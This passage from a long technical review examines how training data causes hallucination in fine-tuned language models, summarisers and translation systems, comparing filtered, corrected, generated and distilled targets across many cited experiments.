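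The gain from the random sample is harder to explain. Training on it raised the checker's score by 5.3 points, about two thirds of the 7.9 points that filtering gained when model versions were chosen the same way. Aharoni and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of this may be chance. Another possibility is that longer training on flawed targets makes a model worse. The ordinary model reached its best checker score after 3,600 training steps and its best ROUGE score only after 15,000. Raters didn't see the random-sample model's summaries, so nobody knows whether people would have noticed the improvement.

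The filtered model's summaries were 87 per cent as long as the human ones, compared with 93 per cent for the ordinary model. Raters still called more of the filtered model's summaries good, but they had been told to reject any inaccurate summary, so this rating is partly another measure of faithfulness.

Every model's summaries were better supported by the source articles than the human summaries were, including those of the ordinary model, which was trained on the human summaries. In a French example about a cholera outbreak in Algeria, the human summary says that 139 people had gone to hospital since 7 August, which the article doesn't mention. The ordinary model didn't add this but did raise the number of suspected cases from 88 to 100. The filtered model wrote that the ministry had announced 41 confirmed and 88 suspected cases on Saturday. Aharoni and colleagues accept these numbers as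 correct, but in the article they come from Friday's bulletin, so this summary also has a small error.

The checker also worked much worse in some languages. In Japanese it passed 69 per cent of the training summaries, the highest share of any language, but raters found only 7 per cent of the human-written Japanese summaries in the test set fully supported. If the training summaries were similar, most of those that passed the filter were still not fully supported. The best filtered model scored only 19 per cent in Japanese.

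### Correcting 100 patient summaries

Hegselmann and colleagues removed or replaced the hallucinations in their 100 doctor-written summaries by hand, keeping the number of examples fixed. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from 2023, once on the originals and once on the corrected versions. They also tested GPT-4 without training it, putting five original examples, five corrected ones or none in its prompt. The same two annotators counted the hallucinations in each model's summaries for 20 new patients, without knowing which model had written each one.

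| Model and examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, trained on 100 originals | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2, trained on 100 corrected | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, shown 5 originals | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, shown 5 corrected | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, shown none | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Llama 2's hallucinations fell by 40 per cent, while its summaries stayed about the same length and left out no more key facts. This is better evidence that the targets cause hallucination than the comparison in 45 languages, because both versions of Llama 2 were trained on the same number of examples about the same patients. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test covered only 20 patients and the counts varied widely between summaries. The version trained on corrected targets still made more than one unsupported statement per summary.

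GPT-4's averages came from totals of 14, 8 and 9 hallucinations. The corrected examples did about as well as no examples, and the flawed ones may have made the model worse.

The two annotators each spent 30 hours annotating the 100 doctor-written summaries. They independently agreed on only about half of the hallucinations and took another 6 hours to settle their disagreements.

### Loss truncation

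Loss truncation uses the loss of the model being trained to decide which examples to ignore, so it needs no annotators or checkers. Kang and Hashimoto devised it for Gigaword, a dataset in which a model writes a headline from a short extract of a news article. In one example, the extract reports that Microsoft is releasing a new operating system, and the headline adds that the release is on Thursday. A model can't predict "Thursday" from the extract, so the headline has a high loss.

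Kang and Hashimoto sorted 300 headlines by hand and found that 35 per cent needed facts missing from the extract. Those headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80 per cent needed such facts.

The method has three steps:

1. Train the model on all the data for a while, because its losses mean little at the start.
2. Keep a record of recent losses and find the threshold that separates the highest share, c, from the rest.
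3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for any example above the threshold, so that the model learns nothing from it.

They also give a mathematical reason for ignoring some of the data. Let D be the total variation distance between the model's outputs and the human targets. It is 0 if even an ideal judge can't tell them apart and 1 if the judge always can. For any share c of the data that is removed,

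D² ≤ K/2 + 2c + c²

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence on the remaining data, meaning the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible. Suppose a model reproduces 90 per cent of the targets perfectly and gives the other 10 per cent zero probability. Its ordinary loss is infinite, although D is only 0.1. With those targets removed, K is zero and the formula guarantees that D is at most 0.46. This is a loose limit, but the ordinary loss gives none.

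The formula holds whichever examples are removed, so it doesn't guarantee a more faithful model. Any gain in faithfulness depends on whether the high-loss examples are the unsupported ones.

Human-written headlines in the Gigaword dataset often contain unsupported content. Kang and Hashimoto trained a model on these data while ignoring the 60 per cent of examples with the highest losses. They then generated many headlines with the model and picked at random from the most probable tenth. Crowd workers gave these headlines an average factual accuracy score of 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines and 3.51 for an ordinary model using beam search, a standard way of finding probable outputs. Some of the gain may come from selecting probable headlines rather than from ignoring high-loss examples.

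Flores and Cohan found that loss separated unsupported targets from the others less well on five other datasets. They called a target unsupported if it contained a name, date, number or, in some medical data, a medical condition that was missing from the source. After one pass through the XSum data, the average loss was 0.049 for unsupported targets and 0.043 for the others, and the two groups overlapped so much that no threshold could divide them. Loss truncation cut the share of summaries with an unsupported item from 69 to 43 per cent on Cochrane, but only from 77 to 73 per cent on XSum.

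The phrase about current evidence shows why loss truncation can miss unsupported content. After a model has trained on the phrase enough times, every word except the date is easy to predict, and one surprising date barely changes the loss of a long summary. Flores and Cohan therefore tried setting the threshold using only the losses on names, dates and similar items. This lowered the Cochrane rate further, to 21 per cent, but did worse than ordinary loss truncation on XSum, where the unsupported items were, on average, easier for the model to predict than the supported ones.

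### When too little data is left

Removing every flawed example is practical only if enough good ones remain. When Flores and Cohan dropped all targets with unsupported items, XSum still had plenty of training examples (110,745 of 204,045), but Cochrane had only 245 of 3,568. Training on those 245 lowered the hallucination rate from 69 to 37 per cent, but the model's summaries also overlapped much less with the human ones. Deleting only the sentences with unsupported items kept 3,479 examples and gave a rate of 42 per cent.

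Hospital records are harder still. In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022) trained models to write the description of a hospital stay from all the earlier notes. Hegselmann and colleagues used the same kind of description as a source. An automatic test classed 59 per cent of the sentences in the human-written descriptions as unsupported by the notes. Strict filtering halved the share of medical terms in the output that were missing from the notes, from 36.8 to 18.4 per cent. A clinician who compared summaries for ten patients rated the filtered model's as much more consistent with the notes but less fluent. Adams and colleagues attribute the lower fluency to the small amount of training data, and they preferred rewriting unsupported sentences to filtering.

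Loss truncation barely helped on these records, leaving the share at 36.3 per cent. Adams and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the model learns to hallucinate while training on all the data and doesn't unlearn it afterwards. Flores and Cohan's XSum results fit this. They started with a model already fine-tuned on the full dataset, and after further training on only the cleaned examples, 69 per cent of its summaries still had an unsupported item.

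### Human-written data as a baseline

Researchers often judge generated training data by comparing it with human-written data. If the human-written targets are the opening lines of BBC articles, a student model trained on generated summaries may hallucinate less only because those opening lines contain so much unsupported content. A fairer test would filter both sets with the same checker, cut them to the same size and train a student on each. If the generated data then lost its advantage, the unsupported content in the human targets would explain the original difference.

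The error rate of the human data should also be measured with the same checker. For English BBC opening lines, Maynez and colleagues' annotators found 23 per cent free of hallucination, and Aharoni and colleagues' raters found 30 per cent fully supported, while the entailment model passed 60 per cent. The samples differ, but the gap between the human ratings and the checker's results is too large to ignore.

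Scores based on overlap with human summaries make the problem worse by rewarding a model for copying the writers' habits. Hegselmann and colleagues trained an older summariser, LED, on 80,140 patient summaries, and it beat GPT-4 on ROUGE, an overlap score. But the two medical annotators rated GPT-4's summaries higher than those from a version of LED trained on about 21,000 examples. They preferred GPT-4 on all five criteria, including consistency with the notes.

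## Why generated targets can produce fewer hallucinations

Generated targets may lead to fewer hallucinations than BBC opening lines because they stay closer to the source. Researchers have proposed two other explanations, which could hold even if the human-written targets were perfectly faithful. Generated text may resemble what the student model would have written, which makes it easier to learn from. It may also avoid facts that the student hasn't learned, so that training doesn't teach the student to state things it has no basis for.

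The explanations lead to different advice. If closeness to the source matters, a developer should check the targets and can ignore which model wrote them. If resemblance to the student's own output matters, the student's answers could be better targets than those of a stronger teacher. If unfamiliar facts cause hallucination, the developer has to find out what the student knows before choosing its targets.

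### The Samsung television experiment

Lewis and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer the 534 crowdsourced training questions about the Samsung manual. They trained one student model on the unedited answers and others on versions that the first author, GPT-4o or the larger Llama 3 70B had cleaned. GPT-4o first labelled any error in an answer, then rewrote the answer with as few changes as possible, removing unsupported claims and adding missing information. In an example from the prompt, the rewrite adds the menu path to a statement that the user can adjust Motion Lighting.

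Llama and GPT-4o each generated a set of 416 question-answer pairs, two for every manual section used. GPT-4o cleaned both sets. A final set added 100 "I don't know" examples to Llama's pairs.

The FActScores below cover 50 crowdsourced test questions. The human labels cover those 50 plus 50 harder ones from shopping sites and forums. The manual doesn't contain answers to many of the harder questions, and an appropriate "I don't know" counts as a good answer.

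| Model or training data | FActScore | Hallucinated answers (of 100) | Good answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.908 | 13 | 75 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 0.932 | 9 | 88 |
| Crowdsourced questions, uncleaned answers | 0.880 | Not labelled | Not labelled |
| Crowdsourced, cleaned by hand | 0.881 | 14 | 69 |
| Crowdsourced, cleaned by Llama 3 70B | 0.820 | Not labelled | Not labelled |
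| Crowdsourced, cleaned by GPT-4o | 0.897 | 13 | 70 |
| Generated by GPT-4o | 0.912 | 9 | 78 |
| Generated by Llama 3 8B | 0.921 | 7 | 82 |
| Generated by Llama 3 8B, with "I don't know" examples | 0.946 | 6 | 91 |

The students trained on generated pairs scored higher than those trained on crowdsourced questions, and shorter answers don't explain the difference. On the 50 ordinary questions, the answers from the student trained on Llama's pairs were 44 per cent longer than those from the student trained on the crowdsourced set that GPT-4o had cleaned.

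But a model wrote the answers in every set, so this doesn't compare human targets with generated ones. The two most similar sets are the crowdsourced set cleaned by GPT-4o and the set generated by Llama. Llama wrote the answers in both and GPT-4o cleaned both, so they differ mainly in who wrote the questions. The crowdsourced questions were shorter and more varied, and their wording was less predictable to Llama. They were also more like the test questions, but surprisingly, training on them left Llama slightly below its score without fine-tuning.

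Most of the differences could easily be due to chance. Lewis and colleagues report only one significant difference among these results, between the last student's 91 good answers and the 75 from Llama without fine-tuning. If two models both tended to hallucinate in about 10 per cent of their answers, a gap as large as that between 7 and 13 would still occur roughly one time in five.

The comparison between self-training and distillation is just as uncertain. The student trained on Llama's pairs scored slightly higher than the one trained on GPT-4o's. But when Lewis and colleagues tested the same students on the 534 crowdsourced training questions, which neither had seen, the student trained on Llama's pairs scored slightly lower, at 0.888 compared with 0.896. Neither difference was significant. The two methods seem to work about equally well here, although GPT-4o had corrected the self-trained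 student's targets.

To make the "I don't know" examples, Lewis and colleagues copied 100 training questions, replaced each question's passage with a random one from the manual, and had Llama respond. One response is an apology for finding nothing about selecting Dynamic mode in the section provided. Such a response shows the customer that the system understood the question.

These examples improved the refusals more than they reduced hallucination. Good answers rose from 82 to 91 and answers with miscellaneous errors fell from 7 to 2, but hallucinated answers fell only from 7 to 6. Miscellaneous errors include replies such as "No, this document does not mention HDR 10", which a customer could misread as saying the television lacks the feature. On the ordinary questions, the FActScore rose from 0.921 to 0.946, but annotators found two hallucinated answers from each student.

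### Closeness to the passage

Lewis and colleagues suggest that generated pairs may work better partly because they are more consistently aligned with the passages. This is plausible, since a model that writes a question from a passage can choose one that the passage answers. But nearly all the crowdsourced questions were answerable too. For the 50 crowdsourced questions in the test set, annotators accepted at most one "I don't know" from any model.

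The researchers didn't measure how well the passages supported the training answers, so they didn't test this explanation directly. The cleaning experiments test it indirectly. Correcting the answers by hand should have brought them closer to the passages, but the student's score rose by only 0.001. GPT-4o's corrections raised it by 0.017, which is also too little to mean much with 50 questions.

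Correction had a much larger effect on the patient summaries that Hegselmann and colleagues studied. The doctors' originals contained nearly three hallucinations each, while Llama's short answers about a television manual probably needed much less correction. Closeness to the source is therefore likely to explain more when the human targets are poorly supported, as the BBC opening lines are, than when both sets of targets come from models that were given the passage.

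### Perplexity and familiar wording

Researchers usually measure how familiar a text is to a model by its perplexity. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, give the standard formula. For an input x and a target with T tokens,

PP = exp( − [ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁) ] / T )

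Perplexity is the training loss from earlier, averaged over the tokens and then exponentiated. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Suppose the target is "up to 180 minutes" and the student, given the manual passage, assigns its four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The perplexity is about 1.5. If the target has "240" in place of "180", and the student assigns it a probability of 0.05, the perplexity rises to 2.7. A faithful answer in unusual words can also have a high perplexity, because perplexity depends on wording as well as content.

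In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) found that answers written by language models had lower perplexity than human answers to the same questions. This was true even when the answers came from a different model, which may be why GPT-4o's pairs worked about as well as Llama's own.

They also found that student models learned more from the generated answers. Mistral 7B, a small open model, solved 41 per cent of school mathematics problems before fine-tuning, 43 per cent after training on human solutions and 60 per cent after training on GPT-4's. Extra detail doesn't fully explain the gain. Mistral reached only 51 per cent when trained on human solutions that GPT-4 had expanded into detailed steps, although these were much longer than GPT-4's own. Llama 2 13B gained less from GPT-4's solutions, reaching 43 per cent compared with 36 per cent for human ones. These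 experiments support the idea that familiar text is easier to learn from, but they measured correct reasoning, so they don't show that such text makes a model more faithful.

Lewis and colleagues tested the link with hallucination by mixing their two generated sets. For each passage c, they calculated

ΔPP = PP(q_G, a_G | c) − PP(q_L, a_L | c)

where q_G and a_G are GPT-4o's question and answer, q_L and a_L are Llama's, and Llama without fine-tuning supplies the probabilities. A positive value means that GPT-4o's pair is less familiar to the student.

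They then ranked the passages by ΔPP. The "best blend" used GPT-4o's pairs for the half with the lowest ΔPP and Llama's pairs for the other half. The "worst blend" did the reverse. Both blends covered the same passages and contained equal numbers of pairs from each model, so the choice of topics and the share of GPT-4o pairs could not explain a difference between them.

On the 534 crowdsourced questions, the best blend scored 0.910 and the worst 0.883 (p = 0.001). This is the best evidence in the experiment that the familiarity of training examples affects hallucination. The best blend also scored higher than either unmixed set, but not significantly. All scores come from FActScore, without human labels.

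The result doesn't separate the effect of familiar wording from the effect of closeness to the passage. Llama calculated the perplexities with the passage in its input, so an answer that followed the passage would tend to look more familiar than one that added something, as "180" does in the sleep timer example. The answers in the best blend may therefore have been better supported as well as more familiar. A stricter test would form the blends only from answers that people had judged fully supported.

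Perplexity can also mislead when targets differ only in wording. Ren, Chen and Liu noticed that repetitive or step-by-step answers can have low perplexity even when the student would rarely write that way. They therefore used a measure they call self-aligned perplexity. They had the student answer another question, put that answer in the prompt as an example of style, and measured the perplexity of the candidate target.

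For Mistral 7B on school mathematics, direct answers from Claude had lower ordinary perplexity than step-by-step answers (1.96 against 2.09), but training on the step-by-step answers gave higher accuracy (62.7 per cent against 59.2 per cent). Self-aligned perplexity ranked the two correctly. Across all the tasks, choosing data by self-aligned perplexity gave an average accuracy of 64.2 per cent, only 0.7 points above always using Claude's direct answers.

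### Learning from a teacher's full probabilities

A written target gives the student one correct token at each position. The teacher that wrote it assigned a probability to every possible token, and the student can learn from those probabilities too. If the teacher gives "standby" a probability of 0.7 and "sleep" 0.2 after "the television goes into", the student learns that both words are reasonable and that "standby" is more likely.

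Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, call these probabilities soft labels. They argue that ordinary targets make models overconfident, since training treats every other continuation as wrong, and that this overconfidence contributes to hallucination. Their loss is

L = L_target + α L_teacher

where L_target is the ordinary loss on the written target, L_teacher penalises differences between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, and α sets the weight of the penalty.

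The researchers fine-tuned three small models on Dolly, a general set of instructions and responses. Each of these students had a larger model from the same family as its teacher. They then tested the students on news summaries from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, without training them on either. HHEM, Vectara's checker, scored how consistent each summary was with its article. A second measure, factual rate, used a classifier that compares the student's attention to the article with its attention to its own output.

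The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the largest value of α reported for each student. Higher is better for both measures.

| Student | Articles | Consistency, ordinary → soft labels (%) | Factual rate, ordinary → soft labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | CNN/Daily Mail | 86.3 → 87.7 | 94.8 → 93.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | XSum | 73.8 → 76.2 | 91.2 → 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CNN/Daily Mail | 93.5 → 93.8 | 80.7 → 78.0 |
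| Llama 3.1 8B | XSum | 79.2 → 80.9 | 59.1 → 59.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CNN/Daily Mail | 92.3 → 92.5 | 89.5 → 90.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | XSum | 76.0 → 77.6 | 71.6 → 73.6 |

Consistency rose in all six cases, but by less than half a point in two, and factual rate fell in three. Llama 3.1's consistency didn't improve with smaller values of α. Many of the changes are also no larger than the variation between training runs with different settings. The Llama 2 student also trained on responses written by the teacher, which further complicates its results.

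In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the source article reports that the rugby player Josh Strauss is joining Sale Sharks. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen left out this news and wrote a history of the club, including its stadium and trophies. After training with soft labels, it summarised the article but added that Strauss had signed a "two-year contract". Nguyen and colleagues describe this detail as a minor refinement, but the article text they show doesn't give the length of the contract, so the detail is an extrinsic hallucination under the strict faithfulness rule. They had no human ratings of the summaries, and they warn that a student model can inherit its teacher's errors.

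### Facts that the student doesn't know

The idea that unfamiliar facts cause hallucination comes mainly from closed-book experiments, which measure factuality. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied Google's PaLM 2-S using short factual questions. To find out what the model already knew, they put each question into ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question.

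They sorted the facts into four categories:

- **Highly known (24 per cent):** the most probable answer was correct with all ten prompts.
- **Maybe known (23 per cent):** it was correct with some prompts.
- **Weakly known (17 per cent):** it was never correct, but at least one sampled answer was.
- **Unknown (36 per cent):** none of the 170 answers was correct.

They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on separate development questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. If training stopped at that peak, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all, and its accuracy on test questions was lower the more unknown facts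 the set contained.

A simple formula fitted the results well:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of known facts the model has learned to answer in training, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same ratio for unknown facts. If half of the set is known and half unknown, a model that has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones has a predicted accuracy of about 40.6 per cent. This falls to 36.4 per cent once the model has learned the unknown facts too.

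However, training only on maybe-known facts gave higher accuracy at the best stopping point (43.6 per cent) than training only on highly known facts (40.5 per cent). The maybe-known facts helped the model answer other questions on which its knowledge was unreliable.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". In a set where half the questions were unknown, accuracy rose from 43.0 to 61.8 per cent on the questions the model answered. But the model answered only 58.7 per cent of the questions, so its correct answers fell from 43 to about 36 per 100 questions. The main benefit was that longer training no longer lowered its accuracy on the questions it answered.

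Training on facts a model doesn't know also affects how it responds when it can't answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The model then shifted towards B and C on unfamiliar test questions, although it still tended to answer familiar ones correctly. When they labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model learned to answer other unfamiliar questions the same way. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" labels at random didn't have this effect. The model's guesses resemble the training targets it couldn't predict from its own knowledge, much as the summarisers in the Cochrane experiment learned to add a date without knowing which one.

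Training a model on more accurate text can make its own output less factual. In *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 7B wrote biographies with and without retrieved passages. The passages raised its FActScore, a measure of factuality out of 100, from 39.1 to 55.4. But a student model trained on the biographies written with passages scored 35.7, while one trained on those written without them scored 37.9. Neither student had the passages, so the first was trained to reproduce facts it had no way to find.

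The gap was much larger with preference training, which makes a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one. The model scored 23.5 when the preferred responses were the biographies written with passages, and 41.6 when both the preferred and rejected responses were the model's own biographies, chosen by their FActScores.

Lin and colleagues also compared general instruction training on human-written responses with training on the model's own. Llama 2 70B scored 44.7 on biographies after training on human responses and 48.5 after training on its own. Training on its own responses reduced the average number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 20.6, but slightly reduced the number of correct ones. On another set of factual questions, the model's score fell from 54.4 to 53.3. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* likewise found some generated documents more useful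 than factually correct human-written ones.

### What later work found about unfamiliar facts

The overall share of new facts in the training data is a poor predictor of how much they increase hallucination. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with four attributes, including a university and a field of study, and taught a small Qwen model some of these facts before fine-tuning. A small number of new facts did more harm when the training set contained no known facts of the same type, for example when every fact about universities was new.

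The researchers also found that training on new facts weakened the model's attention to the person's name in the question. Adding a small amount of known material near the end of training largely restored this attention and reduced the errors.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original effect in newer models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. As Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned unknown facts, its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. When they penalised the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, the drop shrank to about 2 points and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. They call this method self-distillation. It resembles training with soft labels, except that the teacher is an earlier version of the student.

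Kaplan and colleagues next tested why the model forgets by teaching it the countries of invented places. Some had names like real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million new facts, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by no more than 4. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. If training on unknown answers had instead taught the model a general habit of guessing, the names and the codes should have done similar damage.

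This is compatible with the results of Kang and colleagues, who studied questions the model already couldn't answer. A model may copy the form of unfamiliar targets when it lacks an answer, and separately lose some answers it used to have. The self-distillation result may also explain why a student's own outputs are safe targets. The student already assigns them high probability, so learning them should change its other outputs less. However, Kaplan and colleagues didn't test ordinary self-training.

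These closed-book experiments don't show what happens when the student has a source. If the input passage gives the longest delay on a Samsung sleep timer, Llama doesn't need to have learned it already, so an unfamiliar fact in a target may do no harm as long as the source states it. The risk comes from facts that the source doesn't state and the student hasn't learned. If GPT-4o adds a true remark about standby power, it may train Llama to add background knowledge if Llama has already learned that fact, but to make things up if it hasn't. Testing this would require two sets of answers to the same passages, one with added facts that the student has already learned and one with added facts that it hasn't.

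## How a generating model's errors reach the model trained on it

A teacher model that generates 10,000 answers repeats the same patterns in all of them, which makes both the answers and their mistakes easy for another model to learn.

Suppose a teacher answers questions about the television manual, and in 60 per cent of the answers that mention standby it adds that the television still draws a little electricity. A student that has learned these answers well gives a comma after "standby" a probability of 0.6 and a full stop 0.4. If it always picks the most probable token, it starts the remark every time. Now suppose human writers also make unsupported additions in 60 per cent of such answers, but begin them in 20 different ways, each in 3 per cent of answers. The full stop, still at 0.4, is now the most probable token, so a student trained on the human answers adds nothing. Both training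 sets contain the same share of flawed answers, but only the student trained on the teacher's answers hallucinates when it mentions standby.

Real cases are less extreme. Many models sample tokens according to their probabilities, in which case both students would make an addition 60 per cent of the time. Human writers can have regular habits too, like the Cochrane phrase about how current the evidence is. The best evidence on how errors spread comes from machine translation, where the worst hallucinations are easy to count.

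### Distillation and back-translation

Developers of translation systems generate training data in two main ways. In distillation, the student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's translations. In back-translation, a model that translates in the opposite direction turns human-written text into the source language. To train a German-to-English system, for example, a developer has an English-to-German model translate English sentences, then uses the German as input and the original English as the target. If the German is a hallucination, the pair trains the student to write English that its source doesn't support, even though a person wrote the target.

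Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, gave an early account of how both methods amplify hallucination. They distinguished detached hallucinations, which are fluent but unrelated to the source, from oscillatory hallucinations, which repeatedly produce the same phrase. In one detached hallucination, a model's translation of a German sentence about rigorous inspections began "blood alone moves the wheel of history".

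The researchers made four versions of a German–English corpus of 160,000 sentence pairs, adding 21,000 mismatched pairs to each. In one version, all the mismatched sentences were different. In another, they paired each of 21 target sentences with 1,000 different sources, so the same wrong translations recurred. The other two versions repeated the sources or whole pairs. They trained a model on each version and used it to generate data. To count likely hallucinations, a program took the 1 per cent of translations least similar in meaning to their sources and picked out those that repeated a phrase or appeared as the translation of several different sentences.

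| Mismatched pairs in the generating model's training data | Hallucinations in distilled data (160,000 sentences) | Hallucinations in back-translated data (1 million sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | Not reported |
| All sentences different | 119 | 5,009 |
| Different sources, repeated targets | 688 | 7,280 |
| Repeated sources, different targets | 124 | 3 |
| Repeated pairs | 136 | 12 |

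The original corpus had only 41 hallucinations by this count, so distillation roughly tripled the number even without added mismatched pairs. In the distilled data, the scattered errors made no difference, while the repeated targets raised the count almost sixfold. Back-translation fits this pattern less well, because scattered errors also led to thousands of hallucinations there. Nearly all of these were translations that the model gave for more than one source, so a model can evidently turn scattered errors into a regular one.

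The program was built to find repetition, so it would miss a detached translation that occurred only once. This biases the results towards the finding about repeated targets. These problems had little effect on ordinary test scores. For German to English, the model trained with repeated wrong targets scored 33.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 33.7 for the model trained on the clean corpus.

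### Students that translated better and hallucinated more

Unlike Raunak and colleagues, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained a student on the generated data. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* covers five translation directions, with 12 to 48 million sentence pairs in each. They trained a large teacher on the original corpus and had it translate every source sentence. They then trained a smaller student on those translations and a baseline model of the same size on the original targets, with no other difference between the two.

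The students beat the baselines by 0.7 to 2.3 BLEU points in all five translation directions, but they also hallucinated more. The table gives the number of hallucinations per 100,000 sentences when each model translated the training sources. A translation counts as an oscillatory hallucination if it repeats a pair of words at least ten times. It counts as detached if the model produces it for at least five different sources and its automatic quality score isn't high.

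| Direction | Oscillatory: teacher | Oscillatory: student | Oscillatory: baseline | Detached: teacher | Detached: student | Detached: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 12 | 21 | 14 | 699 | 648 | 559 |
| German to English | 20 | 32 | 23 | 614 | 583 | 487 |
| Polish to English | 21 | 44 | 48 | 1,203 | 1,192 | 1,107 |
| English to Polish | 16 | 37 | 33 | 1,737 | 1,737 | 1,610 |
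| French to German | 18 | 73 | 45 | 799 | 784 | 666 |

On average, the students produced 31 per cent more oscillatory hallucinations than the baselines and 13.8 per cent more detached ones. The change in oscillatory hallucinations varied widely by language pair, from a rise of about 60 per cent for French to German to a slight fall for Polish to English. Oscillatory hallucinations were also very rare, occurring in less than 0.1 per cent of translations. On separate web text, the students produced more of them than the baselines in three of the five translation directions.

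Detached and oscillatory hallucinations probably have different causes. Teachers had the most detached hallucinations, baselines had the fewest, and students fell in between or matched their teachers, as we would expect if students learn them from the targets. But teachers had the fewest oscillatory hallucinations and students had far more, so the students weren't just copying. Small models seem more prone to oscillation, and training on generated targets usually made it worse.

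Dankers and Raunak also looked for translations that a model had memorised so thoroughly that it could produce them from three quarters of the source or less. One student translated a Polish phrase as "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" even when the researchers cut off the words for football. This is a hallucination in the ordinary sense, because the shortened source doesn't mention sport. Memorisation of this kind was 57 per cent more common in students than in baselines, as a share of the original targets that each model reproduced exactly. This is surprising because a student was trained on only about 18 per cent of the original targets, the ones its teacher had reproduced word for word.

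Students also memorised their teachers' own wording. When one student was given only "Electrical industry in Dominican", it added "Republik" and the name of a website, both of which had been in the teacher's translation of the full line. The teacher didn't add them when it was given the shortened source.

On bad training examples, however, the students did better than both the teachers and the baselines. One French sentence about a cheese from the Hamel dairy had a target about a different cheese, described as the most expensive in the world. None of the models reproduced that target, and the student's translation received a higher quality score than the teacher's or the baseline's. Students also scored higher on average across all examples whose original targets scored below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A teacher rarely reproduces a mismatched target that occurs once in millions of pairs,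 so the student usually isn't trained on it. Distillation therefore removed many one-off errors from the corpus but passed on, and sometimes strengthened, errors that followed a pattern. Both average quality and the rate of extreme failures increased.

Something similar can happen in summarisation. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter student that learned summarisation from a larger reasoning model. The student closed 58 per cent of the gap in summary quality with its teacher, and its summaries became more specific and better captured an article's main argument. It did not pick up the teacher's faithfulness, and it still fabricated content when the article was short. A student can learn to include specific details without learning to take them from the article.

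### Improving the teacher's output

Dankers and Raunak tried to reduce the students' hallucinations by improving the teacher before it generated any targets, much as developers have trained models to rewrite documents faithfully. Their method, Adaptive-SeqKD, has three steps:

1. Select 500,000 training examples for which the teacher's translation is confident and almost identical to the original target, leaving out very short sources.
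2. Fine-tune the teacher on these examples for 200 steps, which is brief compared with the 300,000 steps of its original training.
3. Have the adapted teacher translate the whole corpus, and train the student on the result.

The selection uses only the teacher's confidence and its agreement with the human translation, so it needs no checker. Students of the adapted teachers produced 59 per cent fewer oscillatory hallucinations than students of unadapted teachers, with almost no change in BLEU. Memorisation from partial sources also fell in four of the five translation directions.

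As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the teachers on 500,000 randomly chosen examples. Those teachers' students had about 10 per cent more oscillatory hallucinations than ordinary students, although the result varied considerably between translation directions. The benefit therefore came from the choice of examples, not the extra training. The researchers filtered only the teachers' data, and the students still learned from a translation of every sentence.

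The teacher's search method also affects how often students hallucinate. In the main experiment, the teacher used greedy search, which takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps several partial translations and picks the best complete one. In tests on English to German and French to German, beam search reduced the students' oscillatory hallucinations to below the baseline's rate. Translation quality fell slightly for English to German and did not fall for French to German. Detached hallucinations fell only slightly and stayed well above the baseline. This would make sense if greedy search partly causes oscillation, while the teacher assigns high probability to stock replies under either search method. Dankers and Raunak advise against greedy search for distillation, even though beam search over a whole corpus takes more computation.

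### Errors in generated inputs

In relation extraction, a model reads a text and lists the facts in it as triples, such as (Ted, lives in, New York). To make training data, developers sometimes start from the triples and have a language model write a text that expresses them. The student model is then trained with the text as input and the triples as target labels. If the language model writes that Ted lives in New York, "which has a population of 8.4 million", the text contains a fact missing from the labels.

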